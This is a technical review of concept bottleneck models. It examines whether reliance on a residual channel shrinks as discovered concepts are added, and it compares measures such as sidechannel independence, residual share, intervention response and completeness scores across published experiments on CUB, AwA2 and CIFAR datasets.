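# Whether reliance on the residual shrinks as discovered concepts are added to a concept bottleneck model

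## What is a residual channel, and why would adding concepts shrink it?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first scores a set of concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and then computes its prediction from those scores alone. A user can read the scores, see which ones produced the prediction, and correct any that are wrong. An ordinary neural network doesn't allow this, because the values it computes between input and prediction have no names. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern networks under its present name.

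Many later models add a second route from input to prediction, the residual channel, which carries information the concepts miss. Some methods search this channel for missing concepts and add them to the model one at a time. The model should then rely on the residual less with each addition.

### From a photograph to a prediction

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, uses a photograph of a living room as its example. An encoder, usually a large pretrained network, turns the image x into an embedding z, a long vector whose individual numbers mean little. A second component converts the embedding into concept scores c: 0.8 for "indoor", 0.6 for "brightness", 0.1 for "outdoor" and, wrongly, 0.8 for "bed". The last component is usually linear. It computes a weighted sum of the scores for each possible answer, and the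 model picks the answer with the highest sum.

With some invented weights, the total for "living room" is 2 × indoor + 1 × brightness, and the total for "bedroom" is 1 × indoor + 3 × bed. The totals are 2.2 and 3.2, so the model answers "bedroom". If a user sees no bed in the photograph and sets the bed score to 0, the total for "bedroom" drops to 0.8 and the answer changes to "living room", without any retraining. Such corrections are called interventions, and they are a large part of why people build these models.

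Koh and colleagues trained their concept scores on images that people had labelled for each concept, which is expensive. Many later methods instead start from CLIP, a network that maps images and short texts into the same embedding space. Each concept is then a vector, such as the embedding of the word "furry", and its score for an image is its dot product with the image's embedding z. If each row of a matrix W is a concept vector, the scores are c = Wz.

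### What an incomplete concept set costs

The design assumes that once the concept scores are known, nothing else in the image helps to predict the answer. A concept set that satisfies this assumption is called complete for the task. Few sets are complete, and an incomplete set lowers accuracy however well the rest of the model works.

Research on this problem often uses five image datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and most studies use 112 of its attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as concepts. AwA2 has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. LAD has images of animals, fruit, vehicles, electronics and hairstyles, also labelled with attributes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have small pictures of everyday things in 10 and 100 classes, but no concept labels, so researchers must get the concepts from another source.

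CIFAR-100 is a simple example of incompleteness. Its classes fall into 20 groups of five. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, point out that a model whose only concepts are the 20 groups can at best identify the right group and guess among its five classes. Its accuracy is therefore at most 20%, which is well above the 1% from random guessing but too low for a useful classifier.

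*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports how removing concepts affects accuracy on AwA2. With all 85 concepts, a bottleneck model with yes-or-no concept scores named the right animal in 92.3% of test images, close to the 92.5% of an unrestricted network. With nine concepts, accuracy fell to 68.2%. Better recognition of the nine concepts would have closed only part of the gap, because they lacked some of the information needed to tell the animals apart. A linear classifier given their true values reached only 76.2%. Adding a residual to the nine-concept model raised its accuracy to 91.8%.

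The residual gain is the accuracy of a model with its residual minus the accuracy achievable with the concepts alone. Here it is nearly 24 percentage points with nine concepts and about half a point with all 85.

### Four kinds of residual

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, bring many designs under one description: the predictor receives the concepts plus some further information computed from the input. They call the extra route a sidechannel; other papers say "sidepath" or "residual". In the simplest designs the two routes just add up:

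output = concept part + residual part

Designs differ a good deal in what the residual may contain and in what it would mean for the residual to shrink.

The most permissive additive version is a linear layer on the whole embedding. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) first train a linear concept part, AWz, where z is the embedding and A holds the weights from concepts to classes. They then freeze it and train a second linear layer, R, on the full embedding to make up for what the concept part misses. Leaving constants aside, this hybrid model, PCBM-h, outputs AWz + Rz, which equals (AW + R)z. The whole hybrid is therefore one linear classifier on the embedding, and it can express nothing that a linear probe cannot. A linear probe is trained directly on the embedding without concepts, so it serves as the black-box reference for accuracy. On CIFAR-100,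 with 170 concepts, the concept part alone reached 52.0%, the hybrid 68.0% and the probe 70.1%. However, R could also reproduce the probe by itself, which would make the concepts unnecessary.

A residual channel can be made much narrower by building it from a few free vectors. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, but their directions are learned during training. It uses 10 of them alongside 237 named concepts on CIFAR-10, and 15 alongside 372 on CIFAR-100. Each free vector yields one score per image, as a concept does, but has no name. The paper's method, Res-CBM, is therefore designed to replace free vectors with named concepts, one for one.

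In other models the residual is a neural side path. A network computes a set of unnamed features r(x) from the input, and the predictor combines them with the concept scores c to give the output f(c, r(x)). The predictor f can itself be a neural network, in which case the output no longer splits into a concept part and a residual part that can be compared, because the effect of the features can depend on the concept scores. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that randomly drops the entire side path during training, with a fixed probability, so that it must also learn to predict from concepts alone. Users can then remove the path permanently if they want purely concept-based predictions.

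*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides the examples instead of the prediction. A selector sends each image either to an interpretable model that works from concepts or to a separate residual network. The method then builds another interpretable model for the images that went to the network, and repeats. The cycle ends when the interpretable models cover at least 90% of the examples, or when the last network's accuracy falls below 70%. A smaller residual here means that fewer images go to the network, but no interpretable model makes the prediction for those images.

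*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a variant for language models, in which the residual is whatever is left of the model's internal state after subtracting the contributions of its known and unknown concepts.

### One round of concept discovery

In each round, the method looks for what the model's current concept set fails to account for, either in the residual itself or in the inputs where the concept-based prediction is most wrong. It then selects a concept that would account for much of the shortfall, adds it to the set and refits the model. On LAD, Shang and colleagues found in this way that their concept set was insufficient to distinguish honeybees from dragonflies or hawthorns from peaches. Adding the concepts "nectar" and "rough" fixed both confusions.

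*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version. Its candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks embeddings down into a large set of recurring patterns, only a few of which are active at once. The concepts have to match the outputs of a "teacher", a black-box classifier on the same embeddings. Each round runs as follows.

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far, and keep the error R.
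2. Take the inputs with the largest error, and find the parts of them that influence the teacher's output but not that of the concept model.
3. Draw up a shortlist of patterns that are active in those parts.
4. Score each pattern j on the list by ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists its activations over the whole dataset. The score is high when the pattern is active where the error is large and the errors point the same way.
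5. Add the pattern with the highest score, retrain the concept model and compute R again.

The rounds stop when no candidate scores high enough, when accuracy comes within a set distance of the teacher's, when several rounds bring no improvement, or when they reach a fixed limit. The patterns receive names only after the rounds stop, whereas other methods begin with a bank of named candidates and choose among them. In this procedure, R is an error that guides the search, and the finished AnyBottle model has no residual channel. In models that keep one, the channel is trained to supply much of what R measures.

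### The expectation, and a gap in it

Each named concept added to the model should account for part of the prediction that the residual supplied before, so after enough rounds the residual should contribute little. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) base their method on this reasoning in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*. They add concepts to a text classifier that has a parallel residual layer, and after each addition they compute the share of the output that comes from that layer. They take a low and stable share as a sign that the concept set is complete, and then delete the residual layer.

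For linear models on a fixed embedding, part of this expectation follows from the algebra. The residual is needed only for directions in the embedding space that no linear combination of the concept vectors can produce. Each new concept vector that is not a linear combination of the existing ones removes one such direction. Shang and colleagues note that with as many independent concept vectors as the embedding has dimensions, the concept scores preserve everything in the embedding, so a linear residual adds nothing.

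That argument concerns how much the model needs the residual, but a model may use it more than it needs to. In the additive model AWz + Rz, moving any amount M of weight from the concepts to the residual gives (A − M)Wz + (R + MW)z, which makes exactly the same predictions. Training for accuracy alone therefore does not favour one split over another. Freezing the concept part before fitting the residual, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do, prevents this particular shift, but joint training does not. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) found that the residuals in standard models duplicated a substantial amount of the information already in the concepts.

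So residual gain has to be considered together with residual dependence, which is how much a trained model's predictions change when its residual is switched off. Adding concepts could bring the gain close to zero while barely changing the dependence.

For someone who uses the concepts to audit a model or to correct it, dependence is the quantity that counts. An auditor who reads the weights from concepts to answers sees only the part of the prediction that runs through them. Suppose a classifier has learned to report a wine glass wherever there is a dining table. The auditor can delete the weight on "dining table", but any copy of the association in the residual survives the edit. (Even an empty residual would not settle the matter if the concept scores carried information beyond their names, a problem known as leakage.)

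A residual can also stop an intervention from correcting the model's answer. Suppose the living-room model had a residual that added 2 points to "bedroom". When the user sets "bed" to 0 as before, the total for "bedroom" falls only to 2.8. This is still above the 2.2 for "living room", so the model still gives the wrong answer. Koh and colleagues noted in 2020 that a side channel from input to output makes it impossible to intervene on one concept in isolation.

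Marcou and colleagues trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts, then corrected more and more of the concept scores by hand. Accuracy rose with the corrections when the model had 20 residual variables, but barely changed when it had 500. Adding a training penalty for wrong answers after correction made accuracy rise even with 500 residual variables. Concept recognition was about equally good in all of these models, so a user could not have told from the concept scores alone which of them could be corrected.

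## How can reliance on the residual be measured?

Measuring residual gain requires correct labels because the gain is a difference between two accuracies, whereas residual dependence can be measured without them because it compares a trained model only with itself. Researchers have used at least six quantities to measure one or the other, and the same model can appear to rely very little on its residual by one measure and mainly on it by another.

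### Accuracy with and without the residual

The best accuracy that a concept set allows is unknown, so computing the gain requires an estimate of it, and the choice of estimate can change even the sign of the result. On CUB with 22 concepts, the residual model of Marcou and colleagues reached 68.2%. Two models that they trained without a residual reached 47.9% and 49.0%, which gives a gain of about 20 points. A linear classifier given the true concept values reached 84.9%, which would give a gain of about −17 points. The second figure is negative because the classifier had perfect concept scores, which no model working from photographs has, and not because the residual did harm. A fair reference model has to predict its concept scores from the same images as the model with the residual.

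The measured gain also depends on the form of the predictor. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer on the two scores cannot compute this rule, but a small neural network can. Debot and Marra use this case to show that a linear model may need its residual even when the concepts contain all the relevant information, because the residual can supply combinations such as "the first concept without the second". The residual then gives a large gain over a linear reference but none over a neural one.

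Leakage can hide the accuracy gain from adding a residual. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a test on small pictures of clothing with eight concepts. A linear classifier given the true values of these concepts reaches only 60% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2% without a residual, because its concept scores carried information beyond the concepts they were named for. Adding a residual lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. The paper's own model blocks this leakage by limiting which concepts may influence which classes, and adding a residual raised its accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%. A gain near zero may therefore come from a complete concept set, or from scores that already leak the information the residual would have supplied.

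### Predictions with the residual switched off

To measure dependence, one has to switch the residual off without retraining the model. Setting it to zero is the obvious way, but zero may be a value that the residual never takes. Debot and Marra cut its connection with the input instead. Write c for the concepts and z for the residual. In its default mode the model computes

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

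where the sum runs over the possible values of c and z. In bottleneck mode, p(z) takes the place of p(z | x):

p(ȳ | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

Here p(z) is the distribution of the residual over the whole training set. Every input gets the same mixture of residual values, so only the concepts can make predictions differ. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs that get the same label in both modes, and 1 − SIS is the share whose label changes.

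An inequality connects this score with the gain. Labels in bottleneck mode depend on the concepts alone, so their accuracy cannot exceed the best that the concepts allow. Accuracy also cannot fall by more than the share of labels that change. Therefore

1 − SIS ≥ residual gain

provided that the gain is computed against that best accuracy. A model that owes 24 points of accuracy to its residual must change at least 24% of its labels when the residual is off. The gain sets no upper limit, however, so a gain of zero removes only the floor under dependence.

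Any SIS figure comes from a finite test set and has a margin of error. Debot and Marra bound it with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent yes-or-no outcomes:

P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

where n is the number of test inputs. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 1,000 inputs this is √(3.689 / 2,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, so a measured SIS of 60% has a 95% interval from 55.7% to 64.3%. The paper's own example gives 58% to 62% for the same figures, which is too narrow. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,600 inputs.

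Comparing two rounds is harder still. When both rounds use the same 1,000 inputs, each input can add −1, 0 or 1 to the difference between the rounds, which doubles the guaranteed margin to 8.6 points. A paired test that accounts for how many inputs changed can detect smaller differences, but on a small test set it may well miss the effect of a single added concept.

SIS compares only predicted labels, so it doesn't measure changes in confidence. If the residual raises the probability of the chosen answer from 55% to 99% on every input, SIS is still 100%. Imbalanced labels also inflate the score. If 90% of the images are labeled "no" and the model relies entirely on the residual, it will probably answer "no" every time in bottleneck mode, and SIS will be about 90%. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement a constant answer would reach.

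When the residual is an embedding, averaging the predictions over every training example is too slow. Debot and Marra instead gave the predictor a single average embedding or, in models they had trained to depend less on the residual, a vector learned during training. Scores from the two kinds of model are therefore computed slightly differently. An average of many embeddings may also resemble none of them, and a neural predictor can respond to it in odd ways.

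### The residual's share of the score

Where the output is a sum of a concept part and a residual part, it is tempting to read the dependence off the sizes of the two:

residual share = |residual part| / (|concept part| + |residual part|)

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* averages a ratio of this kind over a language model's predictions. Five invented inputs show how this ratio compares with switching the residual off. The task is a yes-or-no question, and the model answers "yes" when the two parts add up to a positive number.

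| Input | Concept part | Residual part | Sum | Label | Label with residual at 0 | Label with residual at its average (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | **no** | yes |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | −1 | no | no | no |

The residual supplies 4.5 of the 13 units of total magnitude, or 35%. Computing the share for each input and then averaging gives 38%. Setting the residual to zero flips one label in five. SIS instead averages over the residual's usual values, which flips no labels, so SIS is 100%.

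The results differ because this residual is mostly a constant, which averaging keeps and zeroing removes. It equals 1 for four of the five inputs, so it does little to tell them apart. The zeroed labels are relevant to someone who plans to delete the residual without adding the constant back, but the averaged labels are a better guide to whether the residual carries information about individual inputs. A third option is to give each input the residual of another input chosen at random. Here that would flip the fourth label one time in four, which is 5% of labels overall.

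The residual's share can change even when the model's output does not. If the constant 0.7 moves from the residual to the concept part, every sum stays the same, but the residual's share drops from 35% to 20%. In a task with many classes, a residual that adds the same amount to every class changes no prediction but still counts towards the share. The share also doesn't show where the residual matters. It is 25% for the first input, where the residual doesn't affect the label, and 67% for the fourth, where it determines the label.

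*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a share of predictive value instead, which works for any predictor. Let v(c), v(r) and v(c, r) be the reductions in prediction error that come from the concepts, the residual and both together. The concepts' credit is their average contribution when they come first and when they come second:

φ_c = ½ [v(c) + v(c, r) − v(r)]

The residual's credit φ_r has the same form, and the paper's measure, concept channel importance, is φ_c / (φ_c + φ_r). The result is 0.5 if either channel alone could predict as well as both together. The paper recommends a value above 0.5, which still allows nearly half of the predictive value to come from the residual.

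Its test on CUB shows how much such a figure depends on training. The researchers removed concepts group by group from two versions of the model, one trained with the residual dropped 10% of the time and the other with it dropped 80% of the time. The importance of the concepts fell below 0.5 in the first version once about 40% of them were gone, but stayed above 0.5 in the second with only about a tenth of them left. Both versions used the same concept sets, so the missing information cannot explain the difference.

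### Shares of weights and of examples

A quicker measure for a linear predictor is the residual's share of the total absolute weight. Debot and Marra plot these weight totals for a model that predicts whether a face is young from concepts such as "gray hair". Weights alone are a poor guide because they depend on the scale of the features. If the absolute concept weights add up to 6 and the residual weights to 4, the residual's share is 40%. Multiplying every residual feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but cuts the share to about 6%. Comparing weights makes sense only after putting the features on a common scale, and even then a large weight on a feature that hardly varies is weak evidence of reliance.

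When a method divides the examples between interpretable models and a residual network, as that of Ghosh and colleagues does, reliance on the residual can be measured by counting the examples that still go to the residual network. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which uses the same kind of selector, defines an interpretable model's coverage as the probability that the selector sends an example to that model, averaged over the training examples. The residual's share is the portion that the interpretable models together do not cover.

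This figure is easy to understand, since an input either goes to the black box or doesn't. But the designer chooses a target coverage for each round, and training then looks for the best selector and interpretable model that meet it, so the residual shrinks partly because of how the method is set up. The informative results are the interpretable models' accuracy at that coverage and which inputs they leave to the black box. If 10% of inputs remain, they could be harmless oddities or cases of the rare disease the classifier is meant to find.

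### Response to interventions

If predictions depend on the concepts, correct concept scores should raise accuracy and wrong ones should lower it. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving the model the correct concepts, then the concepts of another image chosen at random. They then tested the residual by replacing it with a random one. On CUB, with a concept set sufficient for the task, accuracy in percent was as follows.

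| Model | Unchanged | Correct concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Plain residual | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Residual with linear correlations reduced | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| Residual with a penalty on shared information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |

All four models appear to work well when tested only with correct concepts. But the model with a plain residual was still 75% accurate when given the concepts of a different bird, and only 4% accurate when its residual was random. It relied almost entirely on the residual, although the concepts were sufficient for the task. Correct concepts still helped it, presumably by deciding cases where the residual left classes nearly tied. The last two models both reach 96% accuracy with correct concepts, but their accuracy differs widely with wrong ones.

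The interpretation of the random-residual test depends on the concept set. On CIFAR-100, the concepts are the 20 groups, so the residual has to distinguish among the five classes in each group. A random residual should therefore ruin accuracy even if the model uses its concepts fully. Accuracy fell from 60% to 11% for the model with the penalty on shared information, but that drop alone is not evidence that the model relies too much on the residual.

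A strong response to corrections can even run through the residual. Marcou and colleagues treat concepts and residual as correlated random variables. When a user corrects the concepts, their model shifts the expected residual by

Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (corrected concepts − predicted concepts)

where Σ_cc holds the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between residual and concepts. On CUB with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raised accuracy from 68.2% to above 90%. That is more than the 84.9% of a linear classifier with the same true values, so the corrected model was still drawing on its residual.

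Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, likewise found that a residual need not make corrections less effective. They trained models to predict a warning score for hospital patients from only some of the concepts, such as "severe fever", and gave them a residual for the rest. These models gained as much from corrections as a model trained on all the concepts. However, this result does not show how much the residual contributes. Debot and Marra add that the effect of corrections also depends on the architecture and on whether the corrected concept scores resemble those used to train the predictor.

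### Two completeness scores

Some researchers measure the concept set instead of the residual. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network f and ask how much of its accuracy survives if only the concept scores get through. They split the network into a first part, which computes an internal representation, and a second part h, which turns it into a prediction. A learned function g tries to rebuild the representation from the concept scores v(x). The completeness score is

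η = ( sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a ) / ( P[y = argmax f(x)] − a )

where y is the correct label, a is the accuracy of random guessing, and sup_g means the best result over all choices of g. In practice they trained g as a small neural network with 500 hidden units. If a network is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes and the rebuilt version reaches 74%, the score is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.8.

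*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that for a single yes-or-no concept and a two-way classifier, the main term simplifies to the success rate of guessing the classifier's more common answer among inputs with the concept, and likewise among those without it.

Yeh and colleagues also give an example that shows a problem with adding concepts one by one. Suppose m independent concepts are each present half the time, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Any m − 1 of them don't help predict the answer, so the score is 0. Adding the last one raises the score to 1. A round that brings no improvement may therefore have added a concept that is essential in combination with a later one.

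The score evaluates a concept set for a given network and does not involve a residual. It also counts everything that g can extract from the concepts, including patterns that a linear concept part cannot use. A hybrid model can therefore have a score of 1 and still rely on the residual for its predictions.

Havasi and colleagues define completeness through mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

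C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is what the concepts reveal about the label, and the denominator is what the concepts and the input reveal together. C lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the input adds nothing to the concepts. To estimate it, they use a model with a residual z and train a second, small network q(z | c) to guess the residual from the concepts:

C ≈ ( H(y) + E[log E_q(z|c) p(y | c, z)] ) / ( H(y) + E[log E_p(z|x) p(y | c, z)] )

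H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before any evidence, and each second term is the average log-probability the model assigns to the correct label. The model receives the guessed residual in the numerator and the real one in the denominator. If H(y) is 1 bit and the average log-probability is −0.4 bits with the guessed residual and −0.2 bits with the real one, then C is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Havasi and colleagues present the score as a measure of how much a model relies on its residual. Debot and Marra object that it shows only whether the residual contains information that the concepts lack. In their simplest counterexample, the concepts suffice for the task, and a linear layer receives them along with one residual neuron. After training, only the neuron's weight is nonzero. Since the concepts determine the neuron's value, q can predict it, so the numerator and denominator are equal and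 C is 1. But the concepts have no direct effect on the prediction, and a user who inspects the weights learns only that the prediction depends on an unnamed neuron. With the neuron fixed at its average, every input gets the same label, so SIS would be about 50% on a task with two equally common labels.

In another of their examples, the residual produces a logical rule for each input, and the model applies that rule to the concepts. Suppose all five concepts are present and the rule is "yes if all five are present". The rule "always yes" would have given the same answer without using any concept. The user cannot see why a neural network selected one rule over the other, even though C may be high in either case.

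The objection is sound, but the score is still partly useful. A low C still indicates dependence, because it means that predictions get worse when the model uses a residual guessed from the concepts. A high C means that the concepts could in principle replace the residual, through q. This would put a neural network between the concepts and the answer, which is why Debot and Marra average the residual over all inputs instead of guessing it from the concepts.

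### What to record in every round

Measuring only the starting model and the finished one would miss the point at which gain and dependence part ways. A study that wants to know whether reliance shrinks as concepts come in needs the following figures before the first round and after each one, from test inputs that had no part in choosing the concepts:

1. The accuracy of the full model and of a concept-only model trained afresh, with the same concepts and an equally flexible predictor. The difference estimates the gain.
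2. The share of labels that stay the same when the trained model's residual is fixed at its average, and the share when it is zero, next to the agreement that a constant answer would reach.
3. The accuracy with another input's concepts, and with another input's residual.
4. The accuracy that the true concept values allow, where labels for them exist. A concept-only model that beats the best possible use of those values is leaking.
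5. The number of test inputs and the spread over several training runs.

The residual's size and training method have to stay fixed throughout, since changing the drop rate alone can shift reliance on the residual as much as removing half the concepts. It would also help to run a control with the same number of rounds of refitting but no new concepts. Further training alone can move weight between the concepts and the residual, and without the control that shift would be attributed to the new concepts.

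## Does a larger concept set leave less for the residual to add?

For an ideal predictor with unlimited training data, adding a concept can shrink the residual gain but never increase it. Results from experiments with small and large concept sets are mostly consistent with this. But how far the gain falls depends heavily on which concepts the set contains, and 1,000 loosely related concepts can leave more for the residual to add than 150 well-chosen ones.

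### The argument from information

Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and C the concept scores. As before, I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing the scores reduces uncertainty about the answer. I(Y; X | C) is the further reduction from seeing the input as well, so it is the most that any residual could add. The model computes the scores from the input, so they can't contain anything about the answer that the input lacks. The total therefore splits into two parts:

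I(Y; X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

The left side is the same for every concept set. A new concept D raises the first part by I(Y; D | C), which is what D reveals about the answer beyond the existing concepts. This amount is never negative, and the second part falls by exactly as much:

I(Y; X | C, D) = I(Y; X | C) − I(Y; D | C)

A similar argument applies to accuracy. Any rule that predicts from the old concepts also works with the larger set, since the new concept can be ignored. Adding a concept therefore can't lower the best accuracy achievable from the concepts, and it doesn't change the best accuracy achievable from the input.

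Suppose a model recognises the 20 groups of classes in CIFAR-100 perfectly, and every image contains enough information to identify its class. Knowing the group leaves five equally likely classes, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. The table shows the effect of adding three ideal yes-or-no concepts, each of which splits the remaining classes as evenly as possible.

| Concepts | Classes still confused within a group | Information left for the residual | Best accuracy from concepts | Residual gain |
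|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups | all five | 2.32 bits | 20% | 80 points |
| + first concept | a pair and a trio | 1.35 bits | 40% | 60 points |
| + second concept | one pair | 0.40 bits | 80% | 20 points |
| + third concept | none | 0 bits | 100% | 0 points |

The first two concepts each supply almost one bit, but the first lowers the gain by 20 points and the second by 40. The drop in gain after a single round is therefore only a rough guide to how much information the new concept contributed.

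### Limits of the argument

If a new concept D follows from the concepts already in the set, I(Y; D | C) is zero and adding D changes nothing. For example, the concept "animal" adds no information if the set already contains the 20 groups. Real concept scores contain errors, however, so an overlapping concept can still help. When the score for "black wings" is often wrong, a score for "dark feathers" may make up for some of the mistakes. The formula also assumes that the old scores stay the same. If adding a concept involves retraining the others, their new scores may lose information that the old ones contained.

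An extra concept can lower accuracy on new images when training data is limited. The CUB training set of Marcou and colleagues has 4,796 photographs, about 24 per species, and each new concept adds 200 weights to a linear layer, one for each species. Some of these weights will fit chance patterns. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), which applies concept bottleneck models to video, describes a comparable risk of noise and redundancy when a very large set contains similar or irrelevant concepts.

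Some predictors can't use all the information in the concepts. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces mutual information with the information that a given class of predictors can extract. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though it can't increase mutual information. A residual can likewise add usable information for a simple predictor by supplying combinations of concepts that the predictor can't compute.

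A restricted predictor can even get worse as the concept set grows. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna et al., 2026) compared several predictors on CUB, first with seven groups of attributes and then with all 112 concepts. A linear predictor's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 68.6%, but the accuracy of a predictor that used logical rules fell from 60.8% to 0.6%, about the level of random guessing. Its rules require many concepts to be right at once, so a single recognition error can make a rule fail. If each concept score is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all the scores in a 10-concept rule are right 82% of the time, but all the scores in a 100-concept rule are right only 13% of the time.

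The argument also doesn't cover residual dependence. Zabounidis and colleagues note that once the concept set is complete, a residual either has no new information or duplicates what the concepts already contain. The formula doesn't prevent a model from using the duplicate to make predictions.

### Residual stochastic concept bottleneck models

The most direct comparison of set sizes comes from Marcou and colleagues, who trained the same type of model with and without a residual. For each image, their network predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the concepts and the residual:

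(z_c, z_r) ~ N( (μ_c, μ_r), Σ ), where Σ consists of the blocks Σ_cc, Σ_cr, Σ_rc and Σ_rr

Here z_c and z_r are logits, numbers that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities. The model draws a yes or no for each variable from these probabilities, and a linear layer predicts the answer from all the draws. A residual variable has the same form as a concept, but no name and no labels to train on.

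The covariances in Σ let a correction to a concept change the residual. Suppose a concept's logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with some residual logit. Correcting the concept's logit from −1 to 2 then raises the expected residual logit by 1.5. Marcou and colleagues want residual variables that are related enough to the concepts to respond to corrections, but that don't copy them, since copies would add nothing new.

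Training minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights:

1. The concept loss is −log (1/M) Σₘ exp(−Σᵢ BCE(cᵢ, pᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾)). BCE is the standard penalty for a wrong yes-or-no probability, cᵢ is the correct label of concept i, and pᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ is its predicted probability in the m-th of M = 100 random draws.
2. The task loss is the cross-entropy between the correct answer and the average prediction over the same draws.
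3. The precision loss is the average absolute size of the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹. It discourages the model from learning relationships that occur in the training data only by chance.
4. The intervention loss is E[ℓ(f(c, r_c), y)], the average task error ℓ when the final layer f receives the true concepts c and a residual r_c drawn again to fit them.

The reference model has no residual variables and is trained with the first three losses. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, with gains calculated before rounding.

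| Dataset | Concepts | No residual | Residual, first three losses | Residual, all four losses | Gain with all four losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 0.5 |
| CUB | 22 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 19.2 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 0.9 |
| AwA2 | 9 | 68.4 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 23.3 |

On both datasets the residual added a lot to the small concept set and almost nothing to the full one, as the derivation predicts. The half-point difference on CUB is smaller than the residual model's standard deviation between runs, which is 0.7 points. The 19.2-point gain with 22 concepts somewhat overstates the residual's contribution, because the reference model was trained without the intervention loss. When both models use the same three losses, the gain is 15.4 points.

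The two small sets also fall short for different reasons. In both datasets, every image of a species has the same concept labels. In the full sets, each species has a unique combination of labels, and a linear classifier given the true labels is 100% accurate. With only nine AwA2 concepts, some animals share a combination, so even the true labels were not enough to tell them all apart. On CUB, the true labels of the 22 concepts allow 84.9% accuracy, but the model without a residual lost more accuracy to recognition errors than to missing concepts. The residual may have been making up for both.

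In these experiments, Marcou and colleagues tested two set sizes per dataset, making the smaller sets by removing concepts. They kept seven of CUB's 28 groups of related attributes, including bill shape and tail pattern, and nine AwA2 attributes such as "stripes" and "flippers". They trained a separate model for each set instead of adding concepts in successive rounds, and we can't tell from two sizes whether the residual's gain falls steadily or mostly with the first few additions. The models also became narrower as the sets shrank. The black-box network on CUB, whose hidden layer had 20 more units than there were concepts, dropped from 68.6% to 64.8% for this reason alone.

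Marcou and colleagues' test with 20 and 500 residual variables separates what the residual adds from how much the model depends on it. All the models used the same 22 CUB concepts, so the named concepts left out the same information. Corrections barely helped the model with 500 residual variables unless it was trained with the intervention loss, so both the size of the residual and the training loss affected how strongly the model responded to its concepts. The test measures dependence only indirectly, because it did not include switching the residual off.

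In their method, a correction also fails to update some of the information that the residual shares with the concepts. The correction reaches the residual only through the covariances that the model predicts for that image, but the means of the concepts and the residual can also vary together from image to image.

### A similar pattern in another kind of model

De Santis and colleagues provide a second comparison, although they did not set out to study residuals. Their model contains several formulas that map concepts to answers, and a selector weights the formulas based on the input. The selector bypasses the concepts, so it works as a narrow residual channel. With a single formula, the selector has no effect and the model is an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

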